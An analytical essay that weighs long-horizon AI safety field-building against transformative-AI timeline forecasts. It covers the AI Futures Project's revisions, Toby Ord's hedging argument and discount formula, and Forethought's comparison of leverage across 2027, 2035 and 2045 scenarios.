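# The case for long-term AI safety field-building when transformative AI may come soon, and its critics

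## What long-term field-building is and why short timelines threaten it

Field-building is the work of recruiting, training, funding and organising people so that a research or policy field grows. AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and the neighbouring field of AI governance deals with laws, standards and institutions. Running a summer course on how to detect deception in language models is field-building, while writing a paper on the subject is safety research. Field-building is long-horizon when most of its benefit comes five years or more after it starts. That is a problem if AI systems soon do safety research better than people, because a researcher who qualifies in 2032 may then have no useful research left to do.

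A project's payoff lag is the time between starting it and getting most of its benefit. Training fellowships have short lags. They typically pair a newcomer with an experienced researcher for a few months, and a good participant can take a research job within a year. The lag for university groups, in which students run introductory courses and reading groups for other students, depends on whom they attract. A doctoral student may switch topics in months, while a first-year undergraduate is three or four years from full-time work. A doctorate takes roughly four to six years, and a university that wants a new doctoral programme must find money and supervisors before it admits anyone. A book might take two or three years to write and publish, and its readers then need time to act on it. A new academic subfield is slower than any of these, taking about ten years even if it develops quickly, because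 it needs supervisors whose students become supervisors in turn.

These figures are rough because they are based on the usual length of degrees and publishing schedules, not on measurements of when safety projects produced useful results. They also leave out some early benefits, since a doctoral student can publish useful work in the second year.

### What forecasters are forecasting

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Timelines are a forecaster's probabilities for when transformative AI, or some other named milestone, will arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the word in the broad sense, to mean the time until AI has "truly transformative effects on the world". Many forecasters use narrower milestones, which differ from one another. In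 *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people mean when they talk about timelines. They include the development of a system with particular capabilities, the moment when humans are effectively out of the loop in AI research, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and human extinction.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a series of AI capability milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and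 colleagues, 2026) adds a milestone between these two, the Superhuman AI Researcher. Roughly, it is reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have the best human team in the world without AI.

Other forecasters ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no settled definition. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a demanding one. The system must be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. In every primarily non-physical occupation, it must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. More than half of the survey's panel must also agree that such a system exists. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a different four-part definition.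 *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports the average of nearly 2,000 Metaculus forecasts.

| Forecast | Milestone | Dates | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours on Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI, four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None reported |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: mid 2028 (Kokotajlo), mid 2030 (Lifland) | Unclear at the time |
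| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel would recognise it | Medians: 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Medians: November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | Progress as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
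| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated for this figure |

Two people who expect the same progress in AI could still give dates many years apart for these milestones. The Automated Coder covers one occupation inside one company, while the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI covers every desk job in the economy. The institute's definition also excludes a system that meets the performance test at ten times the price of human labour.

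The condition in the institute's survey also makes its median look earlier than it is. The typical expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and then, supposing that it does, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying through gives about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median falls somewhere between those years. (This treats the panel's median answers as if one person had given them all, which is only approximately right.)

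### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. The main evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures each new model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. Kokotajlo had thought this horizon was doubling every five and a half months, and he revised that to every four. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

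The August change was smaller. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two more ways of estimating when the Automated Coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Both gave dates close to those from the time-horizon method, which the authors took as mildly encouraging. Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed widely about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of the Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

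Less than three months later, all of them expected a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, although Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was already November 2027. Lifland's forecast moved more, since Lifland's August median for even the easier Automated Coder was 2030.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR's staff examined Anthropic, one of the companies that train the most capable models, from the inside. They estimated that its AI progress was running at about twice the historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised them, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translated this into a 1.7-fold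 speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. So they went back to simple extrapolations, most of which put the Superhuman AI Researcher between mid 2027 and mid 2028. They also reran their model with only the trajectories that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027.

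The agreement among the extrapolations is less impressive than it seems, because they rely heavily on evidence from one company and much of that evidence is not public. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR noted that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the assessment the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, but points out that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders therefore cannot check the inference that most shifted the forecast. This is a reason to treat the 2027 date as tentative, but not much of a reason to return to the August dates, since METR's staff did see the evidence and had no obvious motive to exaggerate it.

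The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Before August the group had been vague about this. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that some of the authors had been assuming no government would intervene, while the group's supplementary materials implied the opposite, so they settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A date of 2027 is therefore an estimate of how soon the milestone could come, and it would come later if governments or companies slowed development. The authors call for a pause or a substantial slowdown, and their date would no longer apply if they got one.

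### The case for later dates

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but disputes what people infer from it. People with long timelines mostly dispute a later step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. They expect that step to be delayed by work outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other lines of work, and METR's assessment contains no evidence about it. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive, in which case the extra computing power caused some of the acceleration attributed to AI. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, partly disagrees, reading the same findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near and moderate evidence that progress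 will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the most systematic source of late dates, and its record this year is poor. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, six months before METR published. Experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR had already measured a model at three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it somewhat less.

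This counts against 2050, but less than it may seem, because the misses concern benchmarks, revenue and mathematics. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no big effect on overall output or employment by now. A panel can be badly wrong about how fast AI learns to program and still be roughly right about how long AI will take to match professionals in every occupation at a competitive price. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord also still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

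No one can settle this disagreement yet, but people planning field-building still have to choose. Mowshowitz concludes, and it seems right, that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it would fail with no fallback should the decisive events come later.

### The deadline argument

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, a post on how student groups should respond to short timelines, briefly argues against slow field-building. It claims that once AI can do 99% of the jobs people now do fully remotely, human safety researchers will be largely obsolete, and AI systems will do the research if humans still control them. It concludes, "Therefore, fieldbuilding is on a deadline." Here is the strongest form of the argument, with the unstated steps filled in.

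1. AI systems will soon do safety research better than people.
2. From then on, additional human researchers contribute almost nothing. If people still control the AI systems, those systems do the research faster and more cheaply. If people have lost control, it is too late for research to help.
3. People who enter the field by slow routes need several years before they do useful work.
4. Those years will not be over when AI overtakes human researchers.
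5. Nearly all the value of training researchers lies in the research they do once trained.

Slow field-building begun now is therefore close to worthless, and money and effort should go to people who can contribute before transformative AI arrives.

The argument is valid, or nearly so, and short timelines can leave new researchers little or no time to contribute. A student who begins a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If human safety research stops mattering at the end of 2027, the student will have no useful career in it. That career would last one year if the research stops mattering in 2033, the Metaculus median for AGI, and 18 years if it stops mattering in 2050.

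The argument depends heavily on which milestone marks the deadline. The post uses the automation of nearly all remote work, which is close to TED-AI and would come later if Tadepalli's doubts about the last step to superintelligence are right. But safety research is largely a kind of AI research, which involves writing code, running experiments on models and interpreting the results. A defender of the argument can therefore say that a Superhuman AI Researcher is enough, and that the deadline comes in 2027 or 2028 even if AI takes decades to master law or medicine. This version is harder to answer. It is weak mainly because developers can measure progress in AI capabilities fairly well, whereas parts of safety research have no clear test of success, so AI systems may become superhuman at capabilities research before they are trustworthy at safety research.

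The post therefore advises groups to run small, selective programmes and to favour graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. It suggests steering technically skilled students who would need more than three years towards governance, where there is less to learn before starting. It still recommends that groups plan for succession, partly because timelines could turn out longer than expected.

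A commenter under the post disputes its preference for graduate students. The commenter says that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates will often look more promising over a two-year window. If the commenter is right, the third premise is too sweeping, because formal qualifications are a poor guide to how soon someone becomes useful, and some activities that seem slow would produce results in time.

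Most defences of long-horizon work go further than adjusting the lag, and they differ in their assumptions about when transformative AI will arrive. One defence is that it may arrive late. People who make this defence deny that the fourth premise is certain and treat slow field-building as a hedge that is useful if there turns out to be time. They can concede that the work is wasted if AI comes early, and they must accept that each credible revision like November's weakens their case.

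The remaining defences are that the work keeps some of its value, or produces results sooner than its critics suppose, even if AI comes early. These defences contradict the second premise or the fifth. For example, people may still have to direct and check research done by AI systems, or unfinished human research may give those systems a better starting point. Such claims need evidence about how AI systems do research and how institutions respond to them, which better forecasts cannot provide. Someone certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2028 would have to abandon the hedging defence but could consistently keep any of the others.

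## Hedging against later arrival: how much value a slow project keeps

The hedging defence starts from the fact that nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Its fullest statement is *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord that Forethought published in March 2026. Ord thinks most people should stop asking whether timelines are short or long and instead plan for the whole range of dates that informed people find credible.

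Ord argues for a wide range partly because well-informed people from different fields give very different dates, and anyone who settles on a narrow range must think it very unlikely that some of these peers see the matter more clearly. He also points out that individual experts are themselves unsure. Kokotajlo is a leading advocate of short timelines, yet in March he gave TED-AI a median of 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some time after 2050. (An 80% interval leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability.) Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

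Given this uncertainty, planners should prepare for both early and late arrival rather than pick whichever date suits them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord compares them to the leaders of a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it may not have time for anything else. It should also start building earthworks, which could divert the lava if the eruption comes late.

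Ord applies the argument to writing a book. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it, publish it and wait for readers to respond. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that concern too much weight.

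### The discount for early arrival

The same calculation works for any slow project. Let p be the probability that transformative AI arrives before the project pays off, and let r be the retained share, the fraction of the project's value that survives if it does. With probability 1 − p the project delivers everything, and with probability p it delivers only r. The expected share of its value is therefore

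(1 − p) + r·p.

For Ord's book, p = 0.2 and r = 0. To match a project that produces its value immediately, a slow project must be 1/(expected share) times as valuable before any discount.

| Chance that AI arrives first (p) | Retained share (r) | Expected share of value | How many times better the slow project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
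| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.7 |

The middle value of p is close to what Kokotajlo believed in March. Ord reads Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next, or 63% by January 2033. A value of 0.9 would suit someone who accepts the top of the range Lifland and colleagues gave in November, a 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028, and expects most of the remaining probability to fall within the few years after that.

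When r is zero, the required advantage grows without limit as p approaches 1. It doubles from 10 to 20 as p goes from 0.9 to 0.95, so two people who both think early arrival is very likely can still disagree sharply about slow projects. A positive r caps the requirement at 1/r. If a project retains 30% of its value even when AI comes first, it never has to be more than about 3.3 times better than the fast alternative, however likely early arrival is. The 30% is only an illustration. Whether any field-building project retains that much depends on the defences that do not rely on late arrival, and someone who makes only the hedging defence has to use the rows with r = 0.

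The value of p must also account for the possibility that governments or companies slow AI development, which the AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out. Suppose someone puts p at 0.9 if nobody intervenes, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough for the project to pay off. The overall p is then 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. The slow project keeps about a third of its value, so it must be about three times as good as the fast one, instead of ten times. Anyone who puts the 2027 forecasts directly into the formula therefore undervalues slow projects, unless they think a slowdown is very unlikely.

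The formula ignores the lags in fast projects, though a fellowship that takes a year to produce results should be discounted slightly. It also assumes that a project's success is equally valuable whenever AI arrives, whereas *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* considers how much good an effort does in each scenario separately from how likely the scenario is.

### Whether experts still disagree enough

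Ord wrote *Broad Timelines* eight months before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the forecasters who moved their estimates to 2027 might say that the disagreement he relied on has since shrunk. Some of it has. Ord cited the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence, a more demanding milestone, by 2030.

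But informed people also read the new evidence and kept their later dates. Tadepalli points to a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using frontier AI instead of an older model. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. He calculates that this corresponds to AI making each researcher's work about 1.3 times faster, whereas his earlier explanation of METR's findings had used a figure of 7. He also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals on public benchmarks, although it reports less research automation than METR found at Anthropic. That would be odd if automation now determined which company leads.

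Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed this size, the delay would be modest. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would lag the benchmark by less than two years. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Four months of data from one company are not enough to tell whether the gap will keep widening.

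Ord gave other reasons for late dates in the July interview. Reasoning models improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and training can repeat a task many times. Most work can't be checked this way. Ord says an AI learning to run a profitable café by this method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. He also argues that nobody knows how many further benchmarks lie between today's systems and AGI. The November evidence has little bearing on either point.

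The disagreement about timelines is still real and a wide distribution is still reasonable, but a wide distribution does not guarantee that a slow project keeps most of its value. A commenter under Forethought's essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for artificial superintelligence then ran from 2027 to 2195. Even a distribution that wide can put more than half its probability in the next five years. A slow project's value depends on how likely transformative AI is to arrive after the project's payoff date, and much less on whether that probability is spread over ten years or a hundred.

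Averaging helps the hedging defence more. Ord suggests that mixing several experts' distributions is a reasonable approach for readers. Suppose someone is evenly torn between Ord's view, on which a five-year project keeps 0.8 of its value, and a view on which it keeps 0.1. The average is 0.45, so a slow project needs to be only about 2.2 times better than a fast one. If they give Ord's view a one-in-four chance, the average is 0.275 and the slow project needs to be about 3.6 times better. A planner can therefore think that the forecasters who expect 2027 are probably right and still have good reason to fund a slow project that is four times better than the fast one.

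### What the slow forecasts imply

In his argument from disagreement, Ord treats the experts as about equally reliable, but their forecasting record suggests that they are not. In October 2026, Todd published scores of past forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, but AI produced a computer-checked solution to one of those in September 2026. The heads of AI companies did much better. Todd found that when they promised something within six months, someone who expected it in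 six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, also cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams is sympathetic to the sceptics but concludes that their best arguments show at most that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale.

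How much earlier to move forecast dates depends on why past forecasts underestimated progress. Todd gives two causes for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not fully appreciate that when benchmark scores follow a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If forecasters have already adopted the faster trend, they count the same evidence twice when they move the date earlier again because past forecasts were slow.

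Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate, and others were too fast. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but were 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

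The earlier transformative AI is likely to arrive, the better a slow project must be to justify choosing it over a fast one. Ord puts 20% of his probability within five years and 50% within about twelve. Interpolating gives about a third within eight years and a little over 40% within ten. Moving the whole distribution three years earlier, which is roughly how early FrontierMath reached Todd's 2030 forecast, raises p for a five-year project from 0.2 to about a third. The project must then be 1.5 times as good as a fast one. Halving all of Ord's waiting times instead raises p to a little over 0.4 and the requirement to about 1.75 times.

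Even these corrections may be too large for the later part of the distribution, since forecasts about output and jobs were more accurate than forecasts about benchmarks. The record of forecasts that were too slow is a good reason to raise p somewhat, but it doesn't by itself justify raising it from Ord's 0.2 to 0.9. That would also require the claim that AI research is about to accelerate itself.

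### Payoffs that do not come all at once

So far we have assumed that a project's whole payoff comes on one date, and that the loss depends only on whether transformative AI arrives before then. In real projects, the payoff can be spread over time and the loss can depend on other things too.

A project that produces some of its benefit early keeps more of its value than the formula suggests. For example, a doctoral programme might deliver a quarter of its value in each of years two, four, six and eight. If the chance that transformative AI has arrived by those years is 30%, 50%, 60% and 70%, treating year eight as the payoff date credits the programme with 30% of its value. Discounting each quarter of the value separately leaves 70%, 50%, 40% and 30% of the respective quarters, or about 48% of the total.

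Judging a book only by when its payoff starts overstates how much value it would keep if transformative AI came soon. A book starts to have a real effect at five years, but the effect can continue long after that. Ord says he still meets people who work on the biggest risks because they read *The Precipice*. If a new book drew readers into the field at a steady rate from year five to year nineteen, the middle of its payoff would fall in year twelve, Ord's median for transformative AI, and the book would keep only about half its value. New academic fields are more vulnerable to this loss than books, since much of their value comes from the students of their first students.

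How much trained researchers contribute also depends on how long they can work before AI overtakes them. But the formula counts a doctorate as a full success whether the graduate then gets one useful year or eighteen. Most of the value of training projects lies in scenarios where AI comes well after graduation, so the relevant p is higher than the probability that AI arrives before graduation.

The arrival date of transformative AI also depends on the milestone used. Ord's examples are AI that could take over the world, half the population becoming permanently unemployable, and a doubled rate of technological progress. A commenter on Forethought's essay objected that these could come years apart and that people would argue about each of them. Ord agreed that they are vague and could happen at different times, but replied that he wants to forecast the deadline for having an impact, and that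 people would have to guess how a crisper milestone relates to that deadline. His reply is reasonable for his purpose, but it means that different projects have different deadlines. A person who trains alignment researchers should probably use the date when AI surpasses those researchers, and a person who trains regulators might use a later one. Two projects with the same five-year lag can therefore have quite different values of p.

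Another discount applies only if transformative AI comes late. Ord stresses that governments and the leading AI companies will be different in 2035, and perhaps the core technology too, as large language models did not exist nine years ago. A course built around the models of 2026 could be useless by then, even if transformative AI had not arrived. Ord advises being less keen on projects tailored to the details of the present. For field-building, that favours teaching people how to do research over teaching them this year's methods.

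### How often the best option stays best

Ord offers a rule of thumb for people whose best option, before considering AI timelines, would take five to ten years to produce results. He guesses that it remains their best option about half the time once they take timelines into account, mainly because a person's best option is quite often several times better than their second best.

On Ord's probabilities, the discount alone would seldom change the ranking. He puts the chance of arrival within five to ten years at between 0.2 and a little over 0.4, so a slow option needs to be only 1.25 to about 1.75 times as good as a fast one. Options that are several times as good would clear that easily, and should stay best far more than half the time. Another factor that Ord mentions probably brings the figure down. Safety and governance work is more neglected now than it will be later, so direct work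 done now is worth more. If that doubled the value of fast work, a slow option would need to be 2.5 to 3.5 times as good, and a guess of about half would be plausible.

The weak point is the claim about how much people's options differ in impact, for which Ord gives no data. He describes Giving What We Can, which he founded with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also describes the field of AI governance, which Allan Dafoe was trying to found when Ord first met him ten years ago and which now has hundreds of practitioners. These projects grew for years and had effects that no one-year project could match. But they are successes picked out afterwards, so they are little evidence about the many organisations and research fields that were started and forgotten. Ord says in the interview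 that a five-year project can lose 20% or even 50% of its value and still be worth choosing if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. That is true, but the options of a student choosing between a doctorate and a fellowship rarely differ that much.

The guess also depends on when someone thinks AI will arrive. If p, the chance that AI arrives before the slow project pays off, is 0.9, and the project would then keep none of its value, it has to be ten times better than the fast option even before adjusting for neglectedness. Few people have such an option, though the founder of a successful field might.

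Ord also warns against choosing projects based on fear of regret. People imagine feeling like a "chump" if they finish a five-year project just as AI makes it pointless. They would feel the same whether the chance of that outcome had been 20% or 90%, so the feeling is a bad guide to whether the project was worth starting.

### Hedging and betting

Hedging means putting some effort into a scenario that one's main plan does not cover, rather than betting on one scenario as if it were certain. Ord mostly discusses hedging against early arrival, because the world would be least prepared for it, and he recommends giving that scenario somewhat more effort than its probability alone would warrant. Slow field-building is a hedge against later arrival for a community whose main plan assumes that AI comes soon.

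The case for hedging is stronger for a community than for one person because extra effort on the same scenario brings diminishing returns. Suppose that each doubling of the effort devoted to a scenario adds the same amount of good, that early and late arrival matter equally, and that work aimed at one has no value in the other. The best share of effort for each scenario is then equal to its probability. A community that thinks early arrival is 60% likely should devote 40% of its effort to late arrival, and one that thinks it is 90% likely should still devote 10%.

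Those assumptions favour slow work in at least one respect. Another commenter under Ord's essay expects projects aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if timelines are long, and thinks projects aimed at long timelines hold up less well if timelines are short. That seems right for much training, since someone who completes a three-month fellowship in 2027 can still be working in 2040 if AI allows it. Fast programmes therefore provide part of the hedge, and the share for slow ones should be smaller than the probability of late arrival. It should be zero only if fast programmes could supply everything a late scenario needs, including professors and senior officials, whose careers take a decade or more to build.

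It is possible to hedge without choosing between dates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes a strategy in which the research organisation RAND advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody can yet tell which policy towards superintelligence is best. Its recommendations include building regulatory expertise and developing technology to verify international agreements. Both would be useful on several timelines, although a country that starts building them in 2026 still has to finish before they are needed.

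Ord thinks that governments, civil society and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival. But he thinks professionals already working on AI safety hedge strongly against it, with a risk that they have gone further and are betting on it. He is unsure, because it is hard to know everything the community is doing. His evidence is that he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. Pleas are weak evidence of where money and people go, and they may be most common where people think too little is being done.

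A third commenter thinks the community doesn't hedge well even against early arrival. They think too many people try to solve alignment and too few try to slow AI down, while researchers working on other problems created by AI almost never ask how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. This is compatible with Ord's worry, because a community could devote most of its effort to early arrival, choose the wrong projects for it, and neglect late arrival as well. Settling whether the community gives early arrival too much weight would require a count of people and spending by how long the work takes to become useful, and neither Ord nor the commenter offers one.

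Even if the community is over-weighted, not everyone has to change course. Ord recommends that people specialise. Those well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to a position of influence over ten years should not give it up because AI might arrive first. Individuals can stake their careers on a single date without harm, as long as the rest of the community does not stake everything on the same one.

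## Whether early-arrival scenarios should count for more

The break-even figures so far are based on the assumption that success is equally valuable whenever AI arrives. Many people who favour fast work reject this. They argue that an early arrival would be more dangerous and that fewer people would have prepared for it, so effort aimed at it does more good, and early arrival deserves more weight than its probability alone would give it. The amount of good a given effort does in a scenario, regardless of how likely the scenario is, is called leverage. If leverage is twice as high when AI arrives early, someone who gives early arrival a 30% chance should weight it almost as heavily as late arrival (2 × 30 = 60, against 70).

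### How neglect and danger affect leverage

One extra person working on safety can make more difference if transformative AI arrives early, because fewer others will have worked on the problem. If AI takes over its own development at the end of 2027, the only people who will have worked on safety are those already in the field and the few who join next year. By 2035, governments, universities and companies may have put far more people on the problem, in which case someone else would probably have done whatever one extra person contributes. Delaney, who lists considerations on both sides in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the world does not yet take a near-term explosion in AI capabilities very seriously, which gives outsized influence to the people who do.

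The effect of danger is more complicated, because effort achieves nothing if nobody can prevent the disaster. Suppose a given effort always improves the odds of avoiding disaster by the same small proportion. The probability of disaster then changes most when the risk is 50%, and changes less as the risk approaches 0 or 100%. Someone who puts the risk at 50% if AI comes early and 10% if it comes late should think the effort does about 2.8 times as much good in the early scenario. For someone who puts the risks at 90% and 50%, the same calculation favours the late scenario by the same factor.

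Delaney says that people who think disaster is unlikely overall should expect most of the remaining risk to lie in unusually early scenarios, which is a reason to work on those. Delaney adds that if people think disaster is very likely, they should expect that AI probably came late if humanity survives, which is a reason to invest in late scenarios. So two people can agree that early arrival is much more dangerous and still disagree about whether to concentrate on it, and the more pessimistic one may have less reason to do so.

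### Forethought's three scenarios

The most detailed comparison is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which William MacAskill and Mia Taylor wrote in January 2026. Forethought's newsletter published the same text under the title *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*. MacAskill and Taylor call it a rough research note and warn that they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

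MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The AI Futures Project's main forecast for a similar milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is now the end of 2027, the same date as in MacAskill and Taylor's short scenario.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops transformative AI first. Better software drives most of the progress that follows, so takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, is fast. Few industries other than software have adopted AI widely, and there are no binding international agreements. The safety community is rich from its investments in AI companies but doesn't have time to spend most of the money.

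In the 2035 scenario, American developers probably still lead, but China has a substantial chance of leading, and today's front-runners may have fallen behind other companies or a government project. Society has had about a decade to get used to AI at its present level, and takeoff is probably slower. In the 2045 scenario, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower still. The safety community has had about twenty more years to learn and accumulate resources, but it may struggle to use them well if the field is crowded or the important decisions are made in China.

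MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good. One is to reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The other is to make the future better if people keep control, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Let a be the probability of avoiding takeover and v the value of the future if people avoid it, where 0 is as bad as takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. If an effort raises these from a₀ and v₀ to a₁ and v₁, the total gain is

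(a₁ − a₀)·v₀ + a₁·(v₁ − v₀).

The first term is the gain from reducing takeover risk, and it depends on v₀, how good the future would be anyway. Those who argue for concentrating on early arrival usually consider only how much people can reduce the risk, a₁ − a₀, and ignore v₀. If surviving an early arrival tends to lead to a worse future than surviving a later one, preventing takeover is worth less in the early scenario.

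### What the 30 to 50% estimate rests on

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that, if takeover is avoided, the future is worth about 30 to 50% more on 2035 timelines than on 2027 timelines. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires several things to go right. Each author guessed the probability of each requirement, assuming the earlier ones were met. The bottom row is the product of the figures above it.

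| Requirement | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
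| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

(The note gives 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 value, but Taylor's own inputs multiply to about 0.16. This does not affect the comparison between 2027 and 2035.)

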